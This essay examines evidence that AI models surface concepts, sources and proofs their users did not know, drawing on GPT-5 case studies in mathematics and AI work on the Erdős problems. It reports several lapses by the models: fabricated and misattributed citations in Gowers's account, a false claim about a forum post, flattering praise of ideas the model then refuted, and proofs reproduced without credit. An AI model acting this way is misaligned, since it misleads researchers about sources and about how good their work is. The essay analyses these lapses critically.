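# Evidence on AI systems surfacing concepts their users did not know

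## What it means to be given a concept one did not know

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often give people a term, a reference or a connection they did not know. Suppose someone remembers high, wispy clouds that appeared over a grandparent's farm days before a big storm but never brought rain themselves. They can describe the clouds but not name them. A model suggests "cirrostratus fibratus", and the person can then look up photographs under that name to check whether they match.

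*Surfacing* means a model offering a person a concept, source or connection that the person did not ask for by name. What the model surfaces is *unfamiliar* if the person did not know it before the exchange, even if others did. It is *apt* if it fits the person's problem by some test other than the person's feeling that it fits. Aptness is the hardest of these to establish, because a suggestion can feel like a discovery even when it is false or would have suited nearly anybody. *Overseers*, the people responsible for judging an AI system's work or conduct, face the same difficulty when they rely partly on descriptions the system wrote.

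### Why keyword search needs the word first

Keyword search compares the words of a query with the words in an index, so it works for people who already know the right word. *Comparing how Large Language Models perform against keyword-based searches* (2026) gives a small example from a catalogue of social science data. The keyword tool found 34 datasets for "retail" and none for any of 21 misspellings. For "reetail" and "rretail", a search tool that uses a language model returned everything the keyword tool had found for the correct spelling.

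People who know the same object often call it different things. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, studied which words people spontaneously choose for objects in five areas of computer use. In every area, two people favoured the same term with a probability below 0.20. So if a designer files each object under the one word that seems natural to them, a new user's first guess will miss it more than four times in five. Choosing the word more carefully helps little, because "no single access word, however well chosen" covers more than a small share of attempts, according to a passage that the blogger Patrick Durusau quotes from the paper. Furnas and colleagues proposed filing each object under many aliases, weighted by how likely people are to use them, which improved success rates three- to fivefold.

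Their participants at least had a word. Someone without one has to describe the thing, and descriptions share little vocabulary with their targets. *Intended Target Identification for Anomia Patients with Gradient-based Selective Augmentation* (2025), a paper on helping people who lose words, cites measurements of this overlap of 0.55 in a standard search benchmark and 0.25 when people describe films whose titles they can't remember.

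*Overview of the TREC 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue track* (Arguello, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition on this problem. The cloud description comes from its test set of 622 descriptions, 300 of which language models wrote. Each entry had to find the right Wikipedia article among 6.4 million. One score was the reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right article comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on, averaged over all descriptions. The better of two keyword baselines scored 0.11 and the best entry scored 0.63. The baseline placed the right article in its first thousand results for about half of the descriptions, and the best entry did so for nine in ten, so most of the descriptions contained enough information to find the article.

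These are mostly tests of forgetting, though, which differs from never having known. For 150 of the descriptions, the organisers showed people a picture of a celebrity, a landmark or a film. They kept a description only if its writer recognised the picture, could not recall the name, and afterwards confirmed from the Wikipedia page that this was the one. Someone who had never known the term "cirrostratus fibratus" could not confirm it this way, because they would have no memory to match it against. *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran, 2025), which sorts the requests in 1,193 conversations with AI systems, also lists a "refinding request" separately from an "unknown-item search", in which the user describes something to get the term for it.

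### How a model gets from a description to a name

The simplest device of this kind is a reverse dictionary, which takes a definition and returns a word. *Sõnajaht* (2024) presents one in which a language model converts every definition in a dictionary into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a user types a description, the same model converts it too, and the program returns the words whose definitions have the most similar numbers, even if those definitions share no words with the description.

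A chatbot doesn't need stored definitions to find a word from its description. It was trained largely to predict text, using a vast body of writing in which names appear near descriptions, so a good description makes the right name a likely continuation. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2024) tested this by showing models a few descriptions paired with words, followed by a new description. For example, "a small very thin pancake" should lead to "crepe". The researchers acknowledge that their choice of concrete nouns and highly informative descriptions favoured the models. Someone with a half-formed idea can rarely give such an informative description.

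*Web search in Latin America* (2026) explains that a language model can also turn a long conversational message into several queries for an ordinary search engine. In effect, the model guesses the vocabulary that the user lacks. The user then gets one written answer instead of a ranked list, and is less likely to click on the sources or even see which ones they were. The user can easily learn a term without knowing where it came from.

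Matching by meaning can also produce a word that is close to the right one but wrong. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, gave six older models definitions of English words. Depending on the model, 15 to 29 percent of the words never appeared in 21 attempts, and the models rarely hedged but fluently gave another word instead. For the belief that countries should run their foreign relations without consulting other countries, the largest model answered "isolationism" all 21 times. The word was "unilateralism". The same model picked it from four options in every ordering, and produced it in 20 of 20 samples when told that it began with u. Asking a model how sure it is does not help much either, because the models' stated confidence performed at chance level.

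The researchers built their word list to make models fail, and newer models probably fail less, so I would not apply the percentages to current systems.

The kind of mistake matters more. "Isolationism" is a real term from a related topic, and a student who knew neither term would read about countries that withdraw from world affairs. Every surfaced term brings with it a *framing*, the concepts and categories someone uses to pose a question, which determine what that person notices and asks next. A related but incorrect term therefore gives the student the wrong framing.

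### Undiscovered public knowledge

Long before language models existed, published work could contain useful knowledge that nobody had. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, called this "undiscovered public knowledge" in 1986. Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, explains the phrase as published knowledge that goes unnoticed because researchers in separate fields are unaware of one another. Swanson's first example linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes close up.

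*EpiphaNet* describes how Swanson connected fish oil to Raynaud's. Among articles on the disease, he found a few reports that patients' blood was unusually viscous and their red cells less flexible. He then looked for articles on those properties of blood whose titles did not mention Raynaud's, and found that dietary fish oil made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. He compared the titles by hand, according to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*. Together, the two sets of articles implied that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. Swanson (1989) wrote in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* that nobody had proposed this before.

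That letter also reported that a clinical trial had borne him out. The full results, in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), are more modest. The physicians randomly assigned 32 patients to fish oil or olive oil and timed how long their fingers withstood cold. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from about 31 minutes to 46.5 after six weeks. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which no other disease causes, cold no longer set off an attack in five of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients with the secondary form did not benefit, so this small trial supported the hypothesis only for the primary form. It also left open whether Swanson was right about why fish oil helps, since the physicians' own rationale was that fish oil's fatty acids improve how blood vessels respond to a shortage of blood.

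The main caution about this method is that joining two literatures is easy. Whenever one published claim leads from A to B and another from B to C, a researcher can guess that A affects C. Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues, in an essay for the OECD, call the potential number of such guesses astronomical. The hard part is picking out the ones that are novel, plausible and non-trivial. The researchers also describe a trade-off in which hypotheses that depart further from current knowledge are more surprising but, other things being equal, less likely to be true.

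Swanson's own example shows how much selection is needed. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* used a program to rank everything indirectly linked to Raynaud's by the number of shared relationships. Fish oil ranked 1,025th. Magnesium, which Swanson later connected to migraine, ranked 166th on the migraine list. A program that printed the whole list would have included fish oil, but no reader could have called that a discovery. The selected connections also need testing, since, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), the literature can generate candidate connections but only experimental evidence can establish whether they are correct.

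### What a model can surface, and for whom it is new

Swanson's work involved several things that need different checks, though people tend to lump them together when they say a model "found" something for them.

| What the model surfaces | Example | What would settle whether it is right |
|---|---|---|
| A name | "Unilateralism", for a policy that someone can only describe | Whether people who know the subject use the word in that sense |
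| A source | An article on blood viscosity that a Raynaud's specialist never read | Whether the article exists and contains what the model attributes to it |
| A connection between fields | Raynaud's research and fish-oil research deal with the same properties of blood | Whether the two literatures really describe the same thing |
| A new hypothesis | Fish oil will help people with Raynaud's | An experiment |

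A reader can check a name in a dictionary in a minute, while the fish-oil trial took 17 weeks. A single reply from a model may contain all four, and a reader who has confirmed that the name and the article are real may also trust a hypothesis that nobody has tested.

Whether a concept is new also depends on who is learning it. "Cirrostratus fibratus" is new to the person who remembers the farm but familiar to any meteorologist. The fish-oil hypothesis was new to everyone, though each half of it was already known to someone. Some cases fall in between. Smalheiser and colleagues mention findings that no living person has read, and hypotheses proposed in one article and tested in another without anyone noticing the connection.

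Showing that a concept was new to the user requires evidence of what the user already knew, while showing that it was new to everyone requires searching the literature and finding nothing. An empty search is weak evidence because of the vocabulary problem, since an earlier author may have used a different word for the same concept. A user who skips the search may announce as a discovery something that another field named decades ago. A concept that others already knew can still be just as useful to the user as one that is new to everyone.

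### Five conditions for a real case

A report that a model gave someone a concept they did not know holds up if five things are true.

1. The concept was unfamiliar. Memory is a poor witness here, since people forget what they once read. A message in which the person laboriously describes the thing without naming it is better evidence.
2. The concept exists, or the claim is true. The term is in use with that meaning, the source is real, the hypothesis survives its test.
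3. It is apt. "Isolationism" exists and still fails this condition.
4. The person would not soon have found it otherwise. The cloud name is doubtful on this score, because an illustrated guide to clouds might have served within minutes.
5. The person can now do something new with it, such as find the relevant literature, run a test or avoid a mistake.

The last two conditions together concern *informational uplift*, which is how much more a person comes to know or can do with the model than the same person would with the best ordinary alternative, such as a search engine, a librarian or a colleague. Without that comparison, almost any helpful answer looks like a discovery.

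Cases fail in some typical ways. A *fabricated citation* is a model's reference to a source that does not exist or does not contain what the model attributes to it. It fails the condition of truth, however well it seems to fit. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or praise its user at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic model may tell someone that an ordinary thought is a new theory and give it an impressive name. The *Barnum effect* is people's tendency to believe that vague statements describe them specifically, when the statements would fit almost anyone. The psychologist Bertram Forer demonstrated this effect on a class of students.

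Sycophancy and the Barnum effect both lead to a *flattering match*, a suggestion that feels apt because it is pleasing, general or agreeable rather than because it fits the case. To the person receiving it, a flattering match can feel exactly like an apt one. A *swap control* can help tell them apart. The person rates both their own suggestion and one the model wrote for somebody else, without knowing which is which. If the other suggestion seems to fit just as well, the feeling of fit does not depend on the person's own problem.

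## Mathematicians told that their definition already had a name

As a step in a statistical argument, Nikita Zhivotovskiy, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, and four co-authors proved a new theorem about a geometric object they called a ratio cover. In August 2025 Zhivotovskiy did not know where else the theorem might apply, so he gave the statement to GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, and asked for similar known results. GPT-5's answer was that another field already had the concept under a different name. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), a collection of case studies, includes his account.

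### What a ratio cover is

Suppose a statistician knows that some data come from a mixture of two known distributions, but not in what proportions. Each possible mixture is a pair of weights that add up to 1, such as (0.3, 0.7). The statistician wants a short list that contains a tolerable stand-in for each of the infinitely many mixtures. A stand-in works badly if it gives almost no weight to a component that is common in the true mixture, because it then assigns ordinary data a very low probability. Too much weight on a component does less harm. So the statistician requires each true weight to be at most α times the stand-in's weight, and sets no limit in the other direction.

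In general, let K be a set of points with d nonnegative coordinates. A subset A of K is an *α-ratio cover* of K if for every point θ in K there is a point φ in A such that θ_j ≤ αφ_j in every coordinate j.

For the two-component mixtures, the single point (0.5, 0.5) is a 2-ratio cover, since no weight exceeds 1 and 1 is twice 0.5. It is not a 1.9-ratio cover, because 1.9 × 0.5 is 0.95 and the mixture (1, 0) has a weight of 1. No other single point is a 1.9-ratio cover either, because covering both (1, 0) and (0, 1) would require two weights of at least 0.526, which add up to more than 1. Two points are enough, since (0.53, 0.47) covers every mixture whose first weight is above 0.11 and (0.47, 0.53) covers the rest.

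The theorem is that every closed and bounded convex set K has a 32-ratio cover with at most 2^(8d) points. (A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.) In two dimensions that allows 65,536 points, far more than the example needs. The bound is useful because it depends only on the number of coordinates, d, and not on how widely their values range.

Convexity matters because it allows averaging. The average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which is also a mixture and covers every other mixture of the two within a factor of 2. The finished paper by Zhivotovskiy and his co-authors, *Ratio Covers of Convex Sets and Optimal Mixture Density Estimation* (Compton, Lugosi and colleagues, 2026), gives an example where averaging fails, the curve of points (x, 1/x) with x between 1/L and L. The average of two different points on the curve does not lie on it,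 and a cover needs more points as L grows.

### The reply, and why it looked wrong

GPT-5 did not help prove the theorem. Zhivotovskiy asked it for the most relevant results in different areas, giving geometry and statistics as examples. After eight minutes, it answered that an α-ratio cover is essentially an "ε-approximate Pareto set", a concept from multi-objective optimization, a field he had not mentioned.

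Multi-objective optimization is the study of choices judged by several goals at once. An option is Pareto-optimal if no other option is at least as good on every goal and better on one. There can be infinitely many such options, so researchers look for a short list that comes close to all of them. A list is an ε-approximate Pareto set if, for every possible option, it contains one that is at least as good on every goal, to within a factor of 1 + ε.

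A factory might be able to make a tonne of paint a day, a tonne of glue, or any split between the two. Its options are the same pairs of numbers as the mixtures above. Making half a tonne of each gives at least half as much of each product as any other option, for the same reason that (0.5, 0.5) was a 2-ratio cover. The inequality is the same, with 1 + ε in place of α.

GPT-5 named Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's *On the Approximability of Trade-offs and Optimal Access of Web Sources*, a computer science paper from 2000, as the source for this. Zhivotovskiy writes that at first sight the paper seems unrelated and could pass for a hallucination. It opens with the problem of fetching records from websites that differ in cost, delay and quality. Its first theorem is that every multi-objective problem has an approximate Pareto curve whose size is polynomial in 1/ε and in the length of the problem's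 description, which does not resemble a theorem about convex sets. Confirming that the paper existed would not have helped much, since the doubt was about whether it had anything to do with ratio covers.

A proof of only a few lines settled it. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis divide the space of possible values into boxes in which the largest value of each coordinate is 1 + ε times the smallest. They keep one achievable point from every box that contains any. Each discarded point shares a box with a kept point, so it exceeds that point by a factor of at most 1 + ε in any coordinate. The kept points are therefore a (1 + ε)-ratio cover.

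Once the older theorem was restated in the new vocabulary, Zhivotovskiy could compare the two. If the coordinates run from 1/R to R, the older cover has roughly (log R / ε)^(d−1) points. It works for sets of any shape, but its size grows with R. Going from R = 1,000 to R = 1,000,000 doubles the bound in two dimensions and multiplies it by 16 in five. The new theorem applies only to convex sets and does not depend on R, but it gave only a factor of 32, which is far too coarse for someone choosing between real options.

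That comparison gave the statisticians a reason to ask whether a convex set also has a fine cover whose size does not depend on R. They proved that it does, with a size of order (log(1/ε) / ε)^(d−1) for a fixed number of goals. Compton and colleagues announce the new bounds on approximate Pareto sets in their abstract. They also give a second, shorter proof of their main theorem, adapting a method that Diakonikolas and Yannakakis had developed for Pareto curves. This proof reduces the bound from 2^(8d) points to 2^(5d), but it shows only that such a cover exists and does not construct one. So the other field's name for the concept led them to a proof method as well as an application. The paper's acknowledgements mention only funders.

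The theorem was not public at the time, so the model could not have read its authors' remarks about where it applied. For the write-up, Zhivotovskiy also reran the queries in a new temporary session so that earlier conversations could not affect the answers.

### A lemma, a false reference and a true one

The same collection contains an account by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who was at a much earlier stage of his problem. He wanted to show that a sequence of functions, obtained by applying one operation repeatedly, converges. It would help if all the functions lay in a *compact* set, one in which every infinite sequence has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. He suspected that one such set consists of the functions that stay below a Gaussian, or bell curve, and whose Fourier transforms, which describe the waves that make up a function, also stay below one.

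In 22 seconds, GPT-5 gave one user a proof that relied on the Kolmogorov–Riesz lemma, which he had never heard of. He looked up the lemma, found that it was real, and estimated that the exchange had saved him one to three hours.

One of Gowers's two research students then pointed out that, by Hardy's uncertainty principle, the only functions that meet his condition are multiples of the Gaussian itself. Gowers had meant to allow wider bell curves. When he asked about those, GPT-5 answered that compactness fails and gave a family of functions as a counterexample. He believed this until he was writing up the episode. He then put his doubts to GPT-5 Pro, a version that reasons for longer, and it gave a convincing proof that the counterexample did not work and an argument that the set is compact after all.

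One step of that argument relied on a "semigroup version" of Hardy's principle, which the model did not state. When Gowers asked for details, it cited a nonexistent paper and attributed it to an author who had written on closely related topics. After he complained that he could not find the paper, the model cited a real one with the wrong authors' names, and as far as he can tell it contains exactly the result he wanted. He remarks that even hallucinated references can point to real and useful ones. A reader who could not recognise the right theorem, though, would have had no way to choose between the two faulty citations.

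Gowers's students then noticed another gap. The operation might carry functions out of the compact set, and if it did, the result would not be enough for his purpose. The model had answered Gowers's questions, sometimes wrongly, but by his account his students, not the model, twice noticed that he was asking the wrong question.

Gowers also describes testing his own ideas on the model while working on another problem, in which he was looking for graphs that seem random but have no large *cliques*, groups of points that are all joined to one another. He proposed using sets with an odd number of elements as the points and joining two sets when they share an even number of elements. GPT-5 Pro said it liked the idea, but quickly pointed out that the table recording which points are joined would have far lower rank than a random graph's, so a simple calculation could tell the two apart. It also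 said it liked his next idea before refuting it almost as quickly.

When his proposals were vaguer, the model would wrongly endorse them and supply details that did not survive close scrutiny. It also praised ideas that it went on to refute, so he could learn nothing from its praise. The refutations were more useful because they contained arguments he could check.

Gowers concluded in 2025 that no model had yet made a decisive contribution to his work. He compared GPT-5 to a knowledgeable supervisor who mentions something useful in conversation, which by his own rule does not earn joint authorship. That verdict is out of date. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026), he describes a newer model producing what he considers PhD-level research in an hour or so, with no serious mathematical input from him. He adds that when a model's argument looks clever, it often turns out to have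 precedents.

### Someone else's proof

Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan had already started celebrating when they learned that their definition had a name. Their question came from the theory of error-correcting codes, but it can be stated as a puzzle. Several graphs are drawn on the same n points, each joining some pairs of points with lines. For every group of two or more points, at least one graph must have an odd number of lines inside the group. What is the smallest number of graphs needed?

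For three points, one graph is enough if it is the full triangle, because each pair contains one line and the whole group contains three, both odd numbers. Four points need more than one graph, because a single graph would need a line between every pair, and the group of all four points would then contain six lines, an even number. In the original version, each graph is a *parity check*, a test that a valid codeword must pass, and the code must exclude every clique.

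A simple argument with randomly chosen graphs shows that about n are enough. GPT-5 repeatedly answered that about n are also necessary, and gave a series of faulty arguments for this. It also wrote that one of the two researchers had once asked the question on an online forum and received the answer n, but both claims were false. When the researchers challenged it, it produced a correct and elegant proof that at least n/2 graphs are necessary, rounding down if n is odd.

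The proof is short enough to give here. Suppose that n is even and someone claims to manage with n/2 − 1 graphs.

1. Give each point a variable that is 1 if the point belongs to the group and 0 if it does not.
2. For each graph, write down an equation stating that the group contains an even number of its lines. A line counts only if both its ends are in the group, so the equation multiplies variables in pairs and has degree 2.
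3. Add one equation of degree 1, stating that the group has an even number of points.
4. The degrees add up to 2(n/2 − 1) + 1 = n − 1, which is less than the number of variables. By a classical result, the Chevalley–Warning theorem, such a system cannot have exactly one solution.
5. The empty group is a solution, so there is another. It has at least two points, and every graph has an even number of lines inside it, so the claim is false.

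Guruswami and Gopalan then found, without the model, a construction showing that n/2 graphs are also enough. Together with GPT-5's proof that fewer are not enough, this gave an exact answer to a question one of them had been wondering about with another colleague since around 2015. Soon afterwards they learned that Alon (2023) had published the same answer in *Graph-Codes* almost three years earlier. His construction differed from theirs, but his proof that fewer graphs are not enough was, in their words, "exactly the same" as GPT-5's.

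By then they knew what to look for, and they asked GPT-5 Pro in a fresh session whether it knew anything about the question. It gave the answer, sketched the proof and cited Alon's paper, including the theorem number. The original prompt had asked only for the minimum number of checks. A request for a solution can evidently produce the same mathematics as a request for earlier work without naming its author, so it is worth making both requests.

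### How common unattributed reproduction is

Guruswami and Gopalan infer that GPT-5 reproduced Alon's proof without recognising where it came from. The evidence is a little mixed. On other attempts the model set up the right equations but derived a weaker bound from them, which looks more like derivation than recitation. The Chevalley–Warning theorem is also a standard tool, so two people could use it independently. Either way, Alon published first, and anyone who writes up the result has to cite him.

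*LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) calls this "automated plagiarism", meaning misattribution that results from how a model generates text rather than from any researcher's intent. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) uses the same term and explains that a model "produces tokens, not citations". It also reports a concern that an AI system might learn unfinished work from one researcher and suggest it to another. Zhivotovskiy's method carries some of this risk, since he typed an unpublished theorem into a commercial chatbot.

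*LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* goes further and calls the missing citations a structural failure. The later exchange about Alon's paper suggests that this is too strong, because the model could supply the citation but didn't when the prompt asked for a solution.

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by language models and asked them to look specifically for similarities to existing work. The experts judged that 24 percent of the documents either paraphrased earlier work or borrowed significantly from it. Those documents did not acknowledge their sources, and automatic plagiarism detectors did not catch them. The documents were research proposals, not answers to mathematical questions, so the percentage does not apply directly here. The experts' instructions matter more, because reviewers who are judging whether an idea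 is new and feasible may not look for earlier versions of it.

Tests on research mathematics have produced similar cases. In the First Proof project, mathematicians set problems for AI systems from their own unpublished research. They chose the first ten questions so that the answers were unlikely to be in the training data, and models solved more than half of them, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). *Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports that human judges of the second batch found that models did better when a problem resembled a published result. In several cases, the models solved the problem by translating a published proof line by line, down to its notation, without citing it.

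*Beyond Correctness* also points out that current mathematical AI systems verify that a proof is correct but not that it is new. A proof checker would have passed GPT-5's argument about cliques without identifying its connection to Alon's work.

### The cases against the five conditions

| Condition | Ratio cover | Kolmogorov–Riesz lemma | Clique-avoiding codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | Yes, apparently to all five authors | Yes, by Gowers's own account | Yes, and the researchers thought it was new to everyone |
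| Real or true | Yes, as the proof from 2000 confirms | Yes | Yes, after several false arguments |
| Apt | Yes, the two definitions use the same inequality | It fitted the question he asked, which was not the one he needed answered | Yes, it answered their exact question |
| Hard to find otherwise | Plausible but untested | No, he expected to need a few hours at most | Doubtful, since the proof was already public |
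| Lets them do something new | Yes, new bounds and a second proof | Some progress on an unfinished problem | Yes, it gave them half of an exact answer |

The fourth row is the weakest. Zhivotovskiy writes that he would otherwise have had to ask several experts and be lucky. That is believable, because a statistician searching for "ratio cover" would not find a paper about web access. But the paper is well known in its own field, and a single colleague in that field might have recognised the definition at once. Nobody tried asking one, so the informational uplift is still his own estimate. For the clique problem, the best ordinary alternative was to ask a specialist in combinatorics, who might have supplied the same proof and attributed it to Alon.

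How these cases were published also limits what they can show. Bubeck and colleagues' paper has 14 authors, seven of whom list OpenAI as an affiliation, although Gowers and Zhivotovskiy do not. OpenAI describes the studies as "curated illustrations" and not a systematic sample. In Scientific American's *What Does GPT-5 Have to Say about Black Holes*, the computer scientist Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, who had no part in the work, objects that the paper gives too little detail for others to repeat the experiments and does not examine what different approaches would have achieved. To their credit, the authors printed the clique episode under the heading "a cautionary tale". Still, a mathematician cannot judge from three good stories how often a reply like the one about Pareto sets will prove useful. Measuring that would require giving a model many unpublished definitions and counting the proposed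 links that turned out to be wrong when a person read the proofs.

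## Forgotten papers and an untried connection in the Erdős problems

A long list of problems better shows how often a model's suggestions hold up. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, wrote more than 1,500 papers and scattered problems through them, some with cash prizes. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website in 2023, at first for his own use. By the end of October 2025 he had listed 1,105 problems and marked 685 "open".

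### What "open" means

The label "open" reflects what Bloom knows. In a disclaimer beside open problems, he warns that papers he is unaware of may partly or completely solve them. According to Bubeck and colleagues, "open" in practice means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution and failed to find one.

Such a search can easily fail. Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, spent some time on Problem 490 as a graduate student before he found that a 1976 paper had solved it. The paper's title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", doesn't identify the problem. Searching for Bloom's problem numbers doesn't help either, because he introduced them decades after many of the relevant papers appeared.

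### Solutions under other names

In October 2025 Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, used GPT-5 to search for solutions to every problem marked open. For each one they gave the model a link to Bloom's page or a screenshot of it, and told it to look for a solution or partial progress despite the "open" label. They ran many of these queries in parallel and also used GPT-5 to filter the replies. They found published solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial results on ten more.

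Sawhney and Sellke write in Bubeck and colleagues' collection that the references were generally accurate and easy to check. They saw no case in which GPT-5 falsely claimed to have found a correct reference, though it sometimes overstated partial progress. They do not report how many leads failed.

A solution to Problem 515 went unnoticed for decades. The problem concerns entire functions, such as e^z, which have a derivative at every complex number. Erdős asked whether every entire function f that is not a polynomial has a path to infinity along which |f| grows so fast that the integral of 1/|f|^λ is finite for every positive λ.

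Anyone searching for an answer would look for that integral or for Erdős's name. The 1984 paper that settles the question contains neither his name nor his problem. It is about integrals of e^(−F), where F is *subharmonic*, meaning its value at the centre of a circle is never more than its average around the circle. Substituting F = λ log|f|, which is subharmonic whenever f is entire, turns e^(−F) into 1/|f|^λ, the expression in Erdős's question.

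The theorem applies only if the 1984 paper's definition of "subharmonic" allows a function to equal minus infinity, as log|f| does wherever f is zero. Sawhney and Sellke had to read the paper closely to check this, and GPT-5 helped by pointing out the passages that made the definition clear. GPT-5 later found a 256-page survey that mentions the connection on page 27.

The answer to Problem 1043 was hard to find because of where it appeared, not because of its vocabulary. The problem concerns a polynomial f(z) with leading coefficient 1 and the region of the plane where |f(z)| is at most 1. The question is whether there is always a direction in which this region casts a shadow of length 2 or less. If f(z) = z, the region is a disc of radius 1 and every shadow has length exactly 2. Pommerenke showed in 1961 that the answer is no by giving a region whose shadows are all longer than 2.386. But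 his answer was in a brief remark between two theorems, and the review of his paper in the standard database of mathematical reviews did not mention it. Most of the work behind the remark was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained.

For Problem 750, GPT-5 also added a step to a published result. Erdős wanted a certain kind of graph in which any m points include nearly m/2 with no lines between them. The published result gives a graph in which nearly all of any m points split into two groups with no lines inside either group. GPT-5 observed that the larger group is the set Erdős wanted, an easy deduction that an ordinary search engine would not have made.

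### The announcement and the correction

Sellke's first public summary was accurate. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, he wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025) reported Bloom's reply that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found references rather than new solutions. Weil deleted his post. The Decoder quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, calling the episode "embarrassing".

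Weil had confused what was unfamiliar to Bloom with what was new to everyone. Some of the criticism, however, understated what the model had done. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet". Copying would not have been enough for Problem 750, because the published theorem answered a slightly different question. For Problem 515, someone had to recognise the question in another field's notation. The case studies, which Weil co-authored, appeared a month later and described the ten as "previously published solutions".

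Failed searches were useful too. Bloom and the mathematician Terence Tao began posting cases in which GPT-5 and other models had searched the literature for a solution and found none. Sawhney and Sellke call such a post a "soft certificate" that the literature probably does not contain a solution.

### Seven hundred problems and thirteen answers

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) reported both failures and successes in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. From 2 to 9 December 2025, their team, led by Google DeepMind, ran a research system called Aletheia on all 700 problems then marked as open on Bloom's list. Aletheia is built on the company's Gemini model and includes a component that checks the system's answers in ordinary mathematical prose. Human mathematicians then graded the answers that passed this check.

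| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems marked open | 700 |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's own check | 212 |
| Answers that people could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| Apparently new answers, in the version of 5 February 2026 | 4 |

Even after Aletheia had discarded most of its own attempts, 137 of the 200 answers that people could grade were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were valid but did not solve the intended problem. Some relied on a misprint on the website or an error in Erdős's original wording that made the problem too easy. More often, Aletheia had chosen the wrong meaning of an ambiguous term, such as "convolution", which stands for different operations in different fields. A formal proof checker would not have caught these mistakes, because the proofs were correct.

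In five of the 13 remaining cases, Aletheia reported that the solution had already been published. In four more, it worked out a solution itself, and people later found one in the literature. The other four solutions seem to be new, though two of them answer only one part of a multi-part problem.

The number of new solutions fell as people searched the literature. The team at one point counted nine, and an earlier version of the paper reported five, along with eight that were already published. Problem 935 then turned out to have a published solution, so the 5 February version reports four new solutions and nine published ones. Feng and colleagues write that every such reduction came from finding published solutions, and none from a mathematical error. They were surprised that checking whether a solution was already in the literature took longer than checking whether it was correct.

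The older solutions that Feng and colleagues found had been easy to overlook. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers Problem 1089, and its authors seem not to have known that they had solved an Erdős problem. Problem 397 is a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems Aletheia resolved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. They call their count of new solutions an upper bound, and think it plausible that people had also found the remaining four but never thought them worth publishing.

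The soft certificates are therefore quite weak. Even a team with many mathematicians and its own search system did not find a published solution to Problem 935 until after releasing its results.

### Two amateurs, one old proof and one new method

Problem 333, which concerns sums of sets of whole numbers, is one of the five for which Aletheia found a published solution. While the DeepMind team was still checking its results, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate and one of the paper's authors, was working on the same list with his friend Liam Price. Price had studied some mathematics at college but left without finishing. The two had noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told a problem was unsolved, so they learned to present problems to it as easier than they were.

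Early on Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333. He wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, it was the first case of a language model "fully autonomously resolving an Erdős problem" that no human had resolved. According to Quanta Magazine, another user pointed out within hours that Erdős himself had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto acknowledged the mistake, said it was the second time this had happened to him, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully. He and Price had asked for a proof and received one. The DeepMind team had run Aletheia on the same problem earlier that month, and it had reported that a solution was already in print.

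Price later had a better result with Problem 1196, which GPT-5.4 Pro solved after a single prompt, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. Price says he cannot verify such proofs, but mathematicians verified this one. Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, including Price and Tao, present the result in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026).

The problem is about *primitive* sets, in which no number divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Each number a in the set has the weight 1/(a log a). Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that if every number in the set is large, the sum of the weights can exceed 1 only slightly. The best earlier bound on the sum was about 1.399.

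GPT-5.4 Pro's output suggested using a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current position. The chain starts at some number and repeatedly divides it by randomly chosen factors. From 12, it moves to 6 with probability 0.28, to 3 with probability 0.28 and to 4 with probability 0.44. Each number it visits divides all the earlier ones, so the chain can visit at most one member of a primitive set. The chances of visiting each member therefore add up to at most 1. For a suitable chain, the chance of visiting a is close to 1/(a log a), which gives the conjectured bound.

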